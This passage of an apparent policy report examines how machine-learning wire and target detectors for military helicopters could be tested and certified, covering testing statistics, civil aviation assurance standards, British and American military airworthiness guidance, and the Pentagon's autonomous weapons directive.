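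The December 2024 manual on AI filled the gap in guidance. It requires testers to use withheld test data, evaluate the model inside the complete system, and work with programme managers on getting access to the developer's training data. Test strategies must include a plan for monitoring the system in service and deciding when changes require new tests. The manual deals mainly with supervised learning, the method used to train detectors on labelled images, and excludes generative AI. It gives no number in answer to the official's question, so test agencies have to define adequacy themselves, for example by measuring how closely the test data match the conditions of use.

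The February 2025 guidebook gives non-binding advice on developmental testing. It recommends involving testers from the start of development, partly to make sure that developers are training the model towards the right goal. The common F1 score, for instance, weights misses and false alarms equally, which few crews would accept when detecting wires. If a contractor won't let the government examine the model separately, the guidebook recommends testing the whole system for the usual weaknesses of learned models, such as sensitivity to small changes.

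The Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, still showed both manuals with their original date and no changes in July 2026. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, showed no later edition of the guidebook in June. The log is weaker evidence because it omits a test manual issued in February 2026.

The office that wrote the manuals has since shrunk. According to a GAO audit described in Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in May 2025 that DOT&E be cut from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30. The number was back up to 45 by September. The number of programmes DOT&E oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, though some left the list because their testing was complete or the Pentagon had cancelled them. A programme that leaves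 the list still has to follow the manual on AI, but DOT&E no longer reviews its requests for exceptions. The GAO warned of a greater risk that weapons reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but did not identify a case where this had happened.

According to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy created a board that can waive testing rules not set by law. The law requires operational testing of major programmes, but the details in the testing manuals are department policy, so the board could presumably waive them. An authority that receives a test report should therefore ask which parts of the manuals the programme followed.

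### Failure rates too low to test

The rule of three shows why testing alone can't establish that a serious failure is extremely rare. The last column below assumes a fleet of 100 helicopters, each flying 500 hours a year.

| Failure rate to rule out | Flight hours without a failure | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 6 years |
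| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 600 years |

The middle row shows the wire-strike rate that the authority accepted in the earlier example. Nobody could complete the test for that rate before approving the system, and a single strike would end the test.

Simulation can't fill the gap, because more runs reduce random error but not errors built into the simulation. Under the manual on simulation, testers should report the two kinds of error separately. A million simulated approaches without a miss would show that the detector almost never misses a simulated wire. But if one real wire in 1,000 is of a kind that the simulation leaves out, such as a frayed cable coated in ice, the real miss rate could still be as high as one in 1,000.

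Designers can reduce the reliability they have to prove for a detector by adding independent protection. If a crew would strike a wire only when the detector and a separate radar both miss it, and each misses one wire in 100, the combined miss rate could be one in 10,000. Testing each system to one in 100 takes 299 trials, while testing the combination directly to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The separate tests are not enough if both systems tend to miss the same wires, so testers still have to run them together and count how often one misses a wire that the other has missed.

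After a model is retrained, the old model's flights don't automatically count as evidence for the new one. The National Academies' committee recommended operational testing of every substantive update to a safety-critical system before it enters service, possibly in simulation, with the amount of testing depending on how much has changed. Running both models on the same recorded approaches is a good way to judge how much has changed. If the new model finds 30 wires that the old one missed but misses 10 that the old one found, it finds more wires overall, but testers still have to find out why it misses those 10.

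Evidence can continue to accumulate after approval, but slowly. Thirty units that each make ten landings in dust a year would take ten years to reach 2,995 landings. They would also undercount the misses, because nobody surveys the wires at an ordinary landing site and crews rarely report wires they never saw. Evidence from service is useful only if aircraft record their sensor data and people later check it, which may not happen. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their systems after deployment.

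## Showing that a learned component was developed soundly

Flight testing can't show that a serious failure is extremely rare, so aviation authorities also examine how a company developed its software. If a team writes down what each part must do and checks each part against that description, few errors should remain in the finished software. This approach works for conventional avionics, but two of its most important checks don't work on neural networks.

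### How engineers check conventional software

The main standard for software on civil aircraft is DO-178C, which regulators in the United States, Europe and Canada use. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) explains that the standard sets the development and verification work for each of five software levels, from A to E. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and level E is for software with no effect on safety.

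Suppose a requirement calls for a warning when a helicopter is below 50 metres with its landing gear up. Engineers link the requirement to the lines of code that implement it and to the tests that check those lines. If they can't link a line to any requirement, it may do something nobody asked for, so they remove it or justify it.

They also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run. Code that never runs reveals a missing test or unnecessary code. For example, if no test puts the gear up, the line that sounds the warning never runs. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also take every decision both ways. At level A, they must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For this warning, that takes three tests: low with the gear up, low with the gear down, and high with the gear up.

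The program that runs a neural network is mostly a loop that multiplies and adds, so processing a single image runs nearly all of it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test case can therefore give 100 percent coverage. Because that test could use an image with nothing in it to detect, full coverage shows that the arithmetic runs, but not whether the network can find a wire.

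Requirements also can't be traced to individual weights. A small detector has about 7 million weights, and training adjusts them all together. No requirement explains why one weight is 0.013 rather than 0.014, and nobody can identify the weights that find wires. If the network has learned to mark earth banks as vehicles, there is no stray line of code that would reveal the error.

### Learning assurance from requirements to flight hardware

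Learning assurance is the set of planned activities that show a trained model meets its requirements and performs well on new data. EASA developed much of it with the Swiss company Daedalean, using visual landing guidance as the example in 2020 and visual traffic detection in 2021, according to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021).

In conventional V-shaped development, engineers specify the system in increasing detail down the left side, then check each level on the way up the right. The W-shaped process joins two Vs. The first goes down through requirements, data and training, then up through verification of the trained model. The second goes down through conversion to flight hardware, then up through checks of the complete system.

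Runway landing is the closest public example for a vision system. *LARD 2.0* (Pagetti, Bougacha and colleagues, 2025) describes an open set of images for training detectors to find runways from an approaching aircraft. Its operating conditions start from a cone in which the landing aid must work, within 3 degrees either side of the runway's centreline and on a descent path between 1.8 and 5.2 degrees. At 5 kilometres from the runway, the aircraft is therefore 160 to 455 metres up and no more than about 260 metres to either side of the centreline.

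Requirements apply to what regulators call the machine learning constituent, which is the model together with the data processing it needs. In a thermal wire detector, this would include the software that stretches the image contrast before the network runs and removes duplicate boxes afterwards, and an error in either step can make the detector miss a wire.

The operating conditions then determine which data to collect. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* calls for the distribution of each condition as well as its range. For example, if a maker claims that its component works in dust up to 10 grams per square metre, but 95 percent of its images contain less than 1 gram per square metre, the data span the claimed range but cover most of it thinly.

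Pagetti and colleagues began with the 300 busiest airports and cut the list to 260 by dropping those with poor imagery. They generated views of about 980 runways in five flight simulators and mapping services, and kept 115,259 of the roughly 150,000 images they expected. Removing blurred images was reasonable because the blur came from the mapping services, but applying the same rule to film of real dust would remove the hardest cases.

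The labels also needed correcting, because the open database that supplied the corners of each runway had some positions wrong by several metres. At a distance of 1 kilometre, a 5-metre error moves a corner by about four pixels in these images, a tenth of the width of a 45-metre runway. To correct the database, the researchers trained one network to discard unusable close-ups and another to find the white stripes at the runway's end, from which they recalculated the corners. This saved a great deal of hand labelling, but a consistent error by the labelling network would enter both the training and the test labels, and a detector that reproduced it would score well. Surveying a sample of runways by other means would reveal such an error.

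During training, engineers record the data version, software, settings and random starting values so they can trace a delivered model to the run that produced it. They then freeze the model. An applicant who wants credit for the training process has to qualify the training tools, but EASA prefers applicants to rely on that process as little as possible and concentrate on the frozen model.

Verification of the model uses independent data and includes checks that small changes to an image don't cause large changes in the output. Pagetti and colleagues tried a detector on video of a sunny landing in Lanzarote, an airport outside the training set. One landing can show that a detector trained on artificial images can work on real video, but it can't give an error rate. The camera was also in the cockpit, whereas the landing aid's camera would be under the nose. Because the data are limited to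 optimal weather, none of this work supports a claim about landing in fog.

The model installed on the aircraft differs from the one that passes these checks. Developers usually train with 32-bit numbers, while an aircraft's processor may use 8-bit ones. If 8 bits cover the range from −1 to 1, the steps are about 0.008 apart, and a weight of 0.013 becomes 0.016. Most such changes have little effect, but the confidence for a detected wire could fall from 0.503 to 0.497, and a display with a threshold of 0.5 would no longer show it. Engineers therefore need to run both versions on the same images and compare the detections box by box, because the average score can stay the same even when the converted model misses a wire.

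After that, existing software and hardware standards apply to the code and the processor. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that neither the code nor the processor can show by itself whether conversion preserved the trained model, so engineers have to check this on the integrated system. A maker that later changes the processor has to work out which checks to repeat.

### Why theoretical bounds are too loose

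EASA also asks applicants for quantified generalisation bounds. A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can do on new images than on the images used to measure it. For a fixed model and $n$ independent test images, one standard bound holds with 95 percent confidence:

$$\text{true error} \le \text{measured error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 test images, the margin of error is 1.2 percentage points, so a detector that is wrong on 3 percent of them probably has a true error rate below 4.2 percent.

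A bound based on the training images would be more useful, since it would leave no need to hold images back. But training chose this model precisely because it did well on those images, out of a huge number $M$ of possible models. The bound has to allow for the chance that any of them did well by luck:

$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln 20}{2n}}$$

A network with 7 million weights of 8 bits each can take $2^{56{,}000{,}000}$ forms, so $\ln M$ is about 39 million. Even if all 115,259 runway images were independent, the margin would be about 1,300 percentage points. The bound is therefore useless, because an error rate can't exceed 100 percent. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take nearly 8 billion images.

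The result is so loose because it counts every network that the design could represent, including those that memorise their training images. Tighter bounds give more weight to the networks that training is likely to produce. Some of these fall below 100 percent for large networks, but they usually remain far above the error measured in a test. In practice, an applicant will have to use the first formula, or a similar one, with withheld test images. Like conformal prediction, the formula gives no guarantee for a kind of dust that the test set lacks.

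### Rules first or cases first

EASA published guidance before approving any AI systems. The guidance classifies AI by how much it does without a person, from assistance at Level 1 to advanced automation at Level 3. A system that marks wires for the crew would be Level 1. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, at first EASA will accept only models trained offline on labelled data and won't accept any learned component at development assurance levels A or B. A manufacturer can't claim a lower assurance level just because the network is a small part of a larger system.

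The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual applications. It applies existing processes unless they are clearly inadequate, and settles anything new in an issue paper, which records the evidence that the agency and one applicant have agreed on. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents American manufacturers, supports this approach and wants new rules only where there are real gaps. But *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, which the FAA published in June 2026, recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI.

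EASA and the FAA both handle early applications case by case, although EASA uses its guidance as the starting point. Daedalean lists April 2022 papers from both regulators about its system. EASA's guidance is more useful to a company planning a detector because it sets out the objectives in advance. The FAA's method produces precedents, which are better evidence of what a regulator will accept, but only for similar products.

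### The Collins cruise-level adviser

The clearest precedent is Collins Aerospace software that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. In it, a small neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins gave the FAA test results and a description of the network, its operating conditions, and its training data and process. The two then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the regulations, and the FAA approved an issue paper that sets out the method.

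Kyle Ford of Collins said the company chose a modest function to test the certification path, and worked with the FAA for over a year (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). The adviser is at level D, where a failure has only minor effects, and the pilot can ignore a poor recommendation.

The approval covers a means of compliance, which is an agreed way to show that the product meets the rules. It does not by itself permit anyone to install the product in an aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues call the project a valuable pathfinder, though one of them works for Collins.

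The network also avoids most of the difficulties of computer vision. The old algorithm can presumably supply the right answer for any input, so engineers can create as many test cases as they like. If the network had five inputs, testing every combination of 20 values for each would take 3.2 million tests, which a computer can easily run. A thermal image has 327,680 pixels, too many to test this way, and no algorithm can supply the right answer for a real scene in dust. The precedent shows that the FAA will accept a neural network in principle, but the maker of a wire detector could reproduce little of the evidence.

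### What is still in draft

On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. The comment period closed in March 2026. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments in September, and a second proposal will cover individual areas of aviation.

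EASA published the third issue of its concept paper on 3 June 2026, also as a proposal, and comments closed on 12 August. It adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules (EASA, 2026). The second issue already covers the main technical steps for a detector that is trained on labelled images and then frozen.

Industry and regulators are also writing a joint standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. They hope it will do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software, and let a maker prepare one set of evidence for both regulators. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee, gave a publication target of June 2026. The first ballot on the draft had drawn about 1,800 comments. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target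 of 31 December. Reports with supporting information and worked examples are due in mid-2027.

The first issue covers only levels C and D, and only models trained offline on labelled data. It leaves out security and human factors, so a manufacturer could follow it completely and still build a display that misleads the crew. The limit at level C may be a bigger problem for brownout, because a detector could well need level A or B if missing a wire can kill a crew who see nothing outside. Its designers might lower the requirement to level C by adding an independent conventional safeguard, such as a radar that can prevent the collision on its own.

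No vision function based on machine learning appears to have been certified for civil aircraft yet. The leading candidate for years has been Daedalean's camera-based traffic detector, which looks for other aircraft. The company originally aimed to have it certified in 2023. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* later gave early 2025 as the date. AIN (2025) reported that regulators had completed two of four audits for level C, and gave the end of that year. In October 2025, AOPA, the US aircraft owners' and pilots' association, reported that civil aviation had yet to certify any safety-critical AI. An EASA manager then suggested early 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, but no announcement of a certificate seems to have followed.

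Certifying the traffic detector would help the maker of a wire detector more than the Collins case does, because it would show what evidence a regulator accepts for images. The maker would still learn little about dust. In *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025), Daedalean's chief executive says the company is training the same cameras to find wires and has only begun work on infrared. He also says each camera keeps working with dust or insects on the lens, but gives no figures.

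### An assurance case for a wire detector

An assurance case connects this evidence to safety through a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AMLAS, which Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, is a method for building the part of the case that deals with a learned component. Bezzecchi and colleagues list it among the influences on ED-324.

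AMLAS has six stages, and each has a template argument for the maker to complete. The maker starts from the safety requirements of the whole system, so a hazard analysis has to come first. If a later stage fails, the maker goes back to an earlier one. For example, if the component misses thin wires during verification, the maker might need to collect more images or narrow the claim.

The table outlines such an argument for this report's hypothetical wire detector, used in air clear enough for crews to find nine in ten wires without it. The top claim is that a crew using the detector will hit no more than one wire per 100,000 flight hours.

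| Stage | Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The detector may miss one wire in 100 | Hazard analysis, and trials of how many wires crews find | Crews stop looking once they trust the marks |
| Requirements | Marking a wire at 185 metres leaves time to climb clear | Reaction times and climb tests at 40 knots | Crews approach faster |
| Data | The images cover the wires, backgrounds and contrast levels in the claim | Image counts for each combination, and surveyed wire positions | No images of thin wires against trees |
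| Learning | The design and training suit the task | Records of the designs tried and the reasons for the choice | Developers chose the threshold using the test images |
| Verification | The model misses no more than one wire in 100 | 299 independent approaches at new sites without a miss | Several approaches used the same wire on the same day |
| Deployment | The model works as well in the aircraft, and the crew learn when it can't | Box-by-box comparison on the flight processor, and monitor trials in dust | A new processor or camera |

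The first row is probably the weakest. If crews leave the search to the detector, they will hit about one wire per 10,000 hours, ten times the limit, even though the detector meets its requirement. Only trials with crews would reveal this problem, however good the evidence about the network.

The last column is a useful addition to the AMLAS templates because the people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved. A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that its safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because those involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An authority can guard against this by paying an independent team to look for flaws in the argument.

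### Whether a sound process means a sound model

The FAA has objected that ED-324 concentrates on the development process rather than on the model installed in the aircraft. The agency would rather have applicants set requirements for measurable properties of the finished model and show that the deployed system meets them. These properties include its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

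The objection is reasonable because training is partly random. Suppose a team trains the same network twice on the same images, with different starting weights, and the requirement allows at most 10 misses in 1,000 wires. The first model misses 8 and the second misses 14. The process records are equally good for both models, so only testing the finished models would show that the second fails the requirement.

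The committee replies that the standard does take performance into account. SAE International and EUROCAE describe it as performance-based, with requirements for model performance and data quality, and limits on criticality to guard against the unknown. The slides don't set a performance figure, though, so the strength of the reply depends on the requirements each applicant writes.

Process evidence also helps show whether a test result is valid, which the objection leaves out. Suppose two other models each miss 8 wires in 1,000, but one team put neighbouring frames of the same videos in its training and test sets. Only the data records would show that this team's score is worthless as a measure of performance on new video. An authority should therefore ask first for test results on the exact version that will fly, and then use the process records to decide whether to believe them.

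Neither kind of evidence is yet an established way to reach level A. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), a research report by GE, tries another approach, called Overarching Properties. The applicant argues directly that the intended behaviour is right, that the system does what its makers intended, and that anything else it does is harmless. The third argument is likely to be the hardest to make for a neural network, because a finite set of tests can't reveal everything else that a network with 7 million weights might do.

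## Obtaining approval from military authorities

Military authorities approve military aircraft, so a manufacturer that has satisfied EASA or the FAA must still convince a military authority. In the United States, each service certifies its own aircraft. Elsewhere, each country regulates military airworthiness itself. The European Defence Agency has developed common airworthiness requirements and criteria, but only national authorities can put them into force.

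Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act excludes AI supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company also sold a military wire detector to air ambulance operators, the exclusion would not cover the civil version.

### Three approvals for one detector

A military system may need three separate approvals. Airworthiness covers whether the aircraft is safe to fly. System safety covers who the system could hurt, including people on the ground, and how often. Legal review of a weapon covers whether the law of war permits it. A detector that marks both wires and targets has to pass different tests for each approval.

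| Approval | When the detector warns of wires | When the detector marks targets |
|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness | Could a missing or false mark cause a crash? | Could the software disturb the flight displays or distract the crew near the ground? |
| System safety | Who gets hurt if crews trust the marks too much? | How often does a wrong mark endanger friendly forces or civilians? |
| Legal review | Normally none, because a wire warning is not a weapon | Can the crew direct the weapon at military targets in the conditions where they will use it? |

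Evidence for one column does little for the other. A detector that finds the wire on 299 approaches may still label ambulances as trucks.

A system with a serious fault can also pass every review when the reviews are done separately. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot. Security testers look for familiar software weaknesses and safety reviewers check the mechanical parts, but neither group tries deceptive sensor input that would make the robot move dangerously. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, several of whom work in the Pentagon's AI office, propose a single assurance case that combines the safety, security, legal and performance evidence.

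Separate reviews could all approve software that marks targets without anyone having tested it in dust. Airworthiness engineers may accept it because it can't affect the flight controls, safety reviewers because an operator checks every mark, and lawyers because its error rate is low. But the error rate may have been measured only in clear air, and the operator may be unable to check marks in dust.

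### When a mission aid becomes safety-critical

Engineers often separate safety functions from mission functions, which help the crew do their job but can't endanger the aircraft. In *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart of Airbus classify two hypothetical detectors. They assign level D to one that finds the receiving aircraft during aerial refuelling, and level E (no safety effect) to one that marks vehicles, buildings and weapons in a drone's infrared images for a human operator.

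Level E is reasonable if safety means only the safety of the drone, because a wrong mark won't make it crash. It is not adequate if safety includes the people marked as targets. The operator is their main protection, and in the earlier hypothetical example, operators accepted 80 percent of false marks in dust. De Cacqueray and colleagues recommend applying learning assurance to the target marker anyway, but their reason is mission success.

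An authority would also learn little about false marks from their example requirements. The system has to work by day and night, in all four seasons and over several kinds of terrain, but the list omits dust, smoke and fog. The only performance requirement is a minimum mean average precision. Targets appear in 84 percent of the images, whereas on a real flight nearly every frame may contain none. The requirements are only illustrations, but a real programme could easily copy them.

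A function can also become safety-critical without any change to the software. Suppose a company sells, as a mission aid for clear nights, software that marks wires. On those nights, crews find nine in ten wires themselves, so they still find most of them if the marking fails unnoticed. A year later, a military unit is using the software to land in dust, where crews can't see any wires, and the same failure leaves them with no protection.

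The authority can forbid landings that depend on the marks, but it must then check flight recordings to see whether crews obey. Otherwise, it should set the assurance level for use in dust from the start, which costs more but is better for a system whose main attraction is that it works in dust.

### What the British regulator expects

The Military Aviation Authority's October 2025 notice is guidance on AI that influences an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. That scope clearly includes wire marks but may not include target marks. The authority treats AI as conceptually the same as any other way of developing a system, so the applicant needs enough evidence of the right type for the level of assurance required.

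For a certified aircraft, the applicant raises a Military Certification Review Item, in which the applicant and the authority agree how to show that the AI is acceptable. It resembles the issue paper that Collins agreed with the FAA. The authority wants to be involved as early as possible. This is sensible for a detector, because a company that learns after training that it should have measured the dust on every flight would have to repeat those flights.

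For early applications, the authority recommends supervised learning on large, high-quality datasets. It also recommends keeping the model fixed after training and using it only within a defined operating domain. Aircraft then fly the same version that testers examined. If each of 30 helicopters instead adjusted its detector after every flight, the fleet would soon have 30 different, untested models. The authority expects such adaptive systems to bring "significant certification challenges" wherever they affect safety.

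The authority also wants designers to make safety depend less on the AI, for example by adding conventionally developed safety monitors that limit what the whole system can do. For drones that do not need full certification, it scales its scrutiny to the risk to life. An adaptive drone would probably leave a shortfall in assurance, which designers might have to make up for with manual overrides or a kill switch. A kill switch won't correct a false label that an operator has already believed.

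According to the notice, testing "is no substitute for appropriate development assurance". The authority therefore expects applicants to assume that the AI will sometimes behave abnormally and to limit the consequences. It also wants the safety case to state the uncertainty in the risk figures. An applicant who claims that a detector misses one wire in 100 should state how wrong that figure could be in thicker dust.

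Where no suitable standard exists, the applicant can rely on trials, testing and analysis, together with in-service monitoring for "counter-evidence" of safety, such as missed wires. The notice has no worked example or numerical target, so the outcome depends largely on what each applicant negotiates.

### Tailoring the American handbook

American military programmes choose their airworthiness criteria from the handbook MIL-HDBK-516C. These criteria form the aircraft's certification basis, and changing them or the ways of meeting them is called tailoring. The U.S. Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) is a two-page advisory on tailoring the handbook for AI, mainly its section on computer systems and software. Neural networks typically do not meet all of that section's verification expectations, so a programme may need a special architecture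 and its own methods of compliance.

A programme office might, for example, drop the requirement for structural coverage, which reveals little about a neural network. It could instead require independent tests of the frozen model and a conventional monitor that meets all the original criteria. The advisory leaves such choices to the programme office and the Air Force's airworthiness engineers, and recommends that they talk early in development.

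The Air Force groups neural networks with "non-deterministic algorithms", which is slightly misleading for a fixed detector because it normally gives the same output each time it processes the same image. The difficulty is that nobody can predict its output for a new image, and repeating old tests does not help.

Both services want early agreement and a design that protects against the AI's errors. The British notice is more useful to a manufacturer because it describes what such a design might contain. The American advisory applies only to aircraft of the Air Force, its reserve and the Air National Guard, so the maker of a detector for an Army or Navy helicopter has to agree an approach with that service's own airworthiness authority. The Army safety office's hazard analysis would be only part of the evidence. The advisory dates from October 2022, so an Air Force applicant should confirm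 that no newer guidance has replaced it.

### The British directive on dependable AI

Target marks that fall outside the Military Aviation Authority's notice still come under a wider British policy, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). The policy applies from the first research to disposal, and the systems it covers include surveillance software that detects, recognises and identifies objects.

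When the ministry buys a civil robotic or autonomous system for military use, its staff must identify the "military delta", the difference between civil and military operating conditions, and test how much it reduces performance. A detector trained to find power lines for civil helicopters might never have been exposed to brownout or to an opponent trying to deceive it.

Where AI advises an operator, the project should also identify what other sources of information the operator has. This is a good question for the maker of a target marker, because in dust the operator may have only the image the detector uses.

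The directive has limited force in practice. Its cover note describes it as an "aiming point" in many ways, because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Projects that can't comply may tailor the requirements if they assess and manage the extra risk. The ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years, so a new version may replace the November 2024 text soon.

### Human judgement over weapons

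Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also applies to armed systems in the United States. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials can approve weapons that select and engage targets on their own, although in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official describes the directive as maintaining that a human operator has always been in the loop. Lawfare notes that the directive is also misperceived as banning the development of certain weapons.

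Autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, with exceptions such as some supervised systems that defend bases against incoming attacks. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, do not need this review. Aided recognition on an armed helicopter would normally count as semi-autonomous, so the operator's judgement is what justifies its lighter review. If dust prevents the operator from judging the targets the system has marked, the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous, even though the lighter review is no longer justified.

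Semi-autonomous weapons must still be tested realistically, and their displays must be readily understandable to trained operators and give clear feedback on the system's status. For senior review, the Department of Defense also expects a weapon to have demonstrated appropriate performance under realistic conditions. A detector meant for brownout should therefore be shown to work in brownout, whichever category the weapon is in.

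The directive does not cover unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. It may therefore not apply to a detector on an unarmed scout drone, even if the detector marks a target and this leads to artillery fire, as happened in the 4th Infantry Division's exercise. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that treating the whole chain from sensor to weapon as a weapon system would require a new definition.

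According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried a Bloomberg report, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. The new doctrine anticipates systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them. A Pentagon official replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If operators moved from selecting targets to monitoring the software's selections, a weapon now exempt from senior review could need it.

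In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new version, so the January 2023 text is probably still in force. An applicant should check before relying on it.

Other governments use different words. The British ministry bases its policy on meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". The Cove, an Australian Army website, records that 42 states called for meaningful human control in September 2025, while NATO refers to appropriate levels of judgement and care. None of these phrases specifies how much time operators need or what they must be able to see. An authority could make them testable by setting the minimum share of false marks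 that operators must reject in a trial using recordings of flights through dust.

### Where military certification should differ

Military customers may be unwilling to tell a manufacturer where and how they will fly. De Cacqueray and colleagues warn that this secrecy can leave the specified operating conditions incomplete or wrong. The manufacturer then trains the model on the wrong images and tests it against the wrong requirements, so a good score may not show how well the model will work in service. They suggest involving the customer in training and using synthetic images to cover conditions that the customer cannot disclose. The customer would still have to check the synthetic images against its secret ones, because otherwise they would be based only on the manufacturer's guesses.

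Conditions also change faster in war, partly because opponents adapt. A civil runway detector can keep the same model for years, but a military detector may face new decoys within weeks. De Cacqueray and colleagues expect military updates to be more frequent than civil ones, and suggest that the draft standard ED-324 may need changes to allow faster approval. They still consider its basic process highly relevant to military systems. The hypothetical cases come from a manufacturer and stop at requirements and design, so they are better evidence that the standard's paperwork suits military systems than that the resulting detector would be safe.

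*Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems* (Capdevila Llompart, 2023) found that military rules for AI had fallen behind civil ones. Target identification, evasive manoeuvres and links to weapons have no civil equivalent. The thesis considers military-specific certification objectives and a NATO standard. A common standard would be particularly useful for identifying friendly forces, because one country's training images may not include an ally's vehicles.

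### Faster fielding or fuller assurance

The best argument for faster approval is that delay can also kill people. Suppose a fleet has two wire strikes a year in dust. A sound detector would prevent one, while a detector with a hidden fault would add two, because crews would trust it. Early fielding lowers the expected number of strikes if the chance of a hidden fault is below one in three. But early fielding skips the tests that would show whether that chance is one in three or one in 30.

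The risk is harder to justify for target marking, because much of it falls on bystanders while soldiers gain the benefit. The authority also has no reliable count of how often people mark the wrong vehicle without the software, so it can't show that the software does better.

American policy now favours speed. Under Project Agincourt, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created in September 2026, the Pentagon plans a new way of buying autonomous systems. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes Pentagon leaders promising that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems grow. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Army also wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous reconnaissance and target acquisition by the 2028 financial year.

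Combat can expose a detector to conditions that no test range has, but errors are hard to count there. Commanders notice the hostile vehicles that the software finds, but they may never learn which ones it missed or that a vehicle it marked as hostile was civilian. The National Law Review article describes a Senate proposal for a robotics command with its own authority over operational testing. That could speed up approvals, but the organisation that wanted a system fielded would also judge whether it was ready.

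A memorandum on counter-drone systems shows how approval could be faster. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces the official announcement. Approval authorities must treat delay as an operational risk and should normally complete legal reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. They can grant interim or conditional approval when testing indicates that the risk is low or manageable. If they refuse a request, they must record why. If they do not act within 30 days, the applicant notifies the Secretary's office. DefenseScoop reported a corrected copy of what appears to be the same memorandum on 10 November (Vincent, 2026).

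Thirty days is enough time to review a good test report but too short to fix a weak one, because flying 299 approaches takes two months at five brownout landings a day. The announcement mentions written reasons only for refusals, so an official who doubts the evidence may find it easier to approve. Requiring written reasons for approvals as well would remove that imbalance and add little work.

Sharing earlier approvals saves time only if the use is the same. For example, approving the Defense Innovation Unit's gun mount for use against drones in an open sky would be no evidence that its software can tell a soldier from a civilian in smoke.

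A week after the presidential order, Senator Gallego (2026) warned in a letter to Hegseth that a hasty rewrite of the directive could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that host countries might respond by restricting American bases. He added that opponents might provoke such incidents by deceiving systems that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. The letter gives no cases, but the experiments on detectors in fog and unfamiliar scenes make the risk of error credible.

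Conditional approval seems the best compromise for wire marks. An authority could first allow them in air clear enough for crews to see most wires, while testers gather evidence in dust. It could also allow target marks labelled "vehicle" but not "hostile". The approval needs an expiry date, or it may become permanent without the missing evidence.

### Keeping approval after fielding

Approval covers the system as tested, but cameras age, units move and developers retrain models. Kapusta and colleagues make approval depend on continued monitoring, with new checks at intervals or after particular events. Directive 3000.09 similarly calls for monitoring to identify when changes in a weapon's design or surroundings require more testing.

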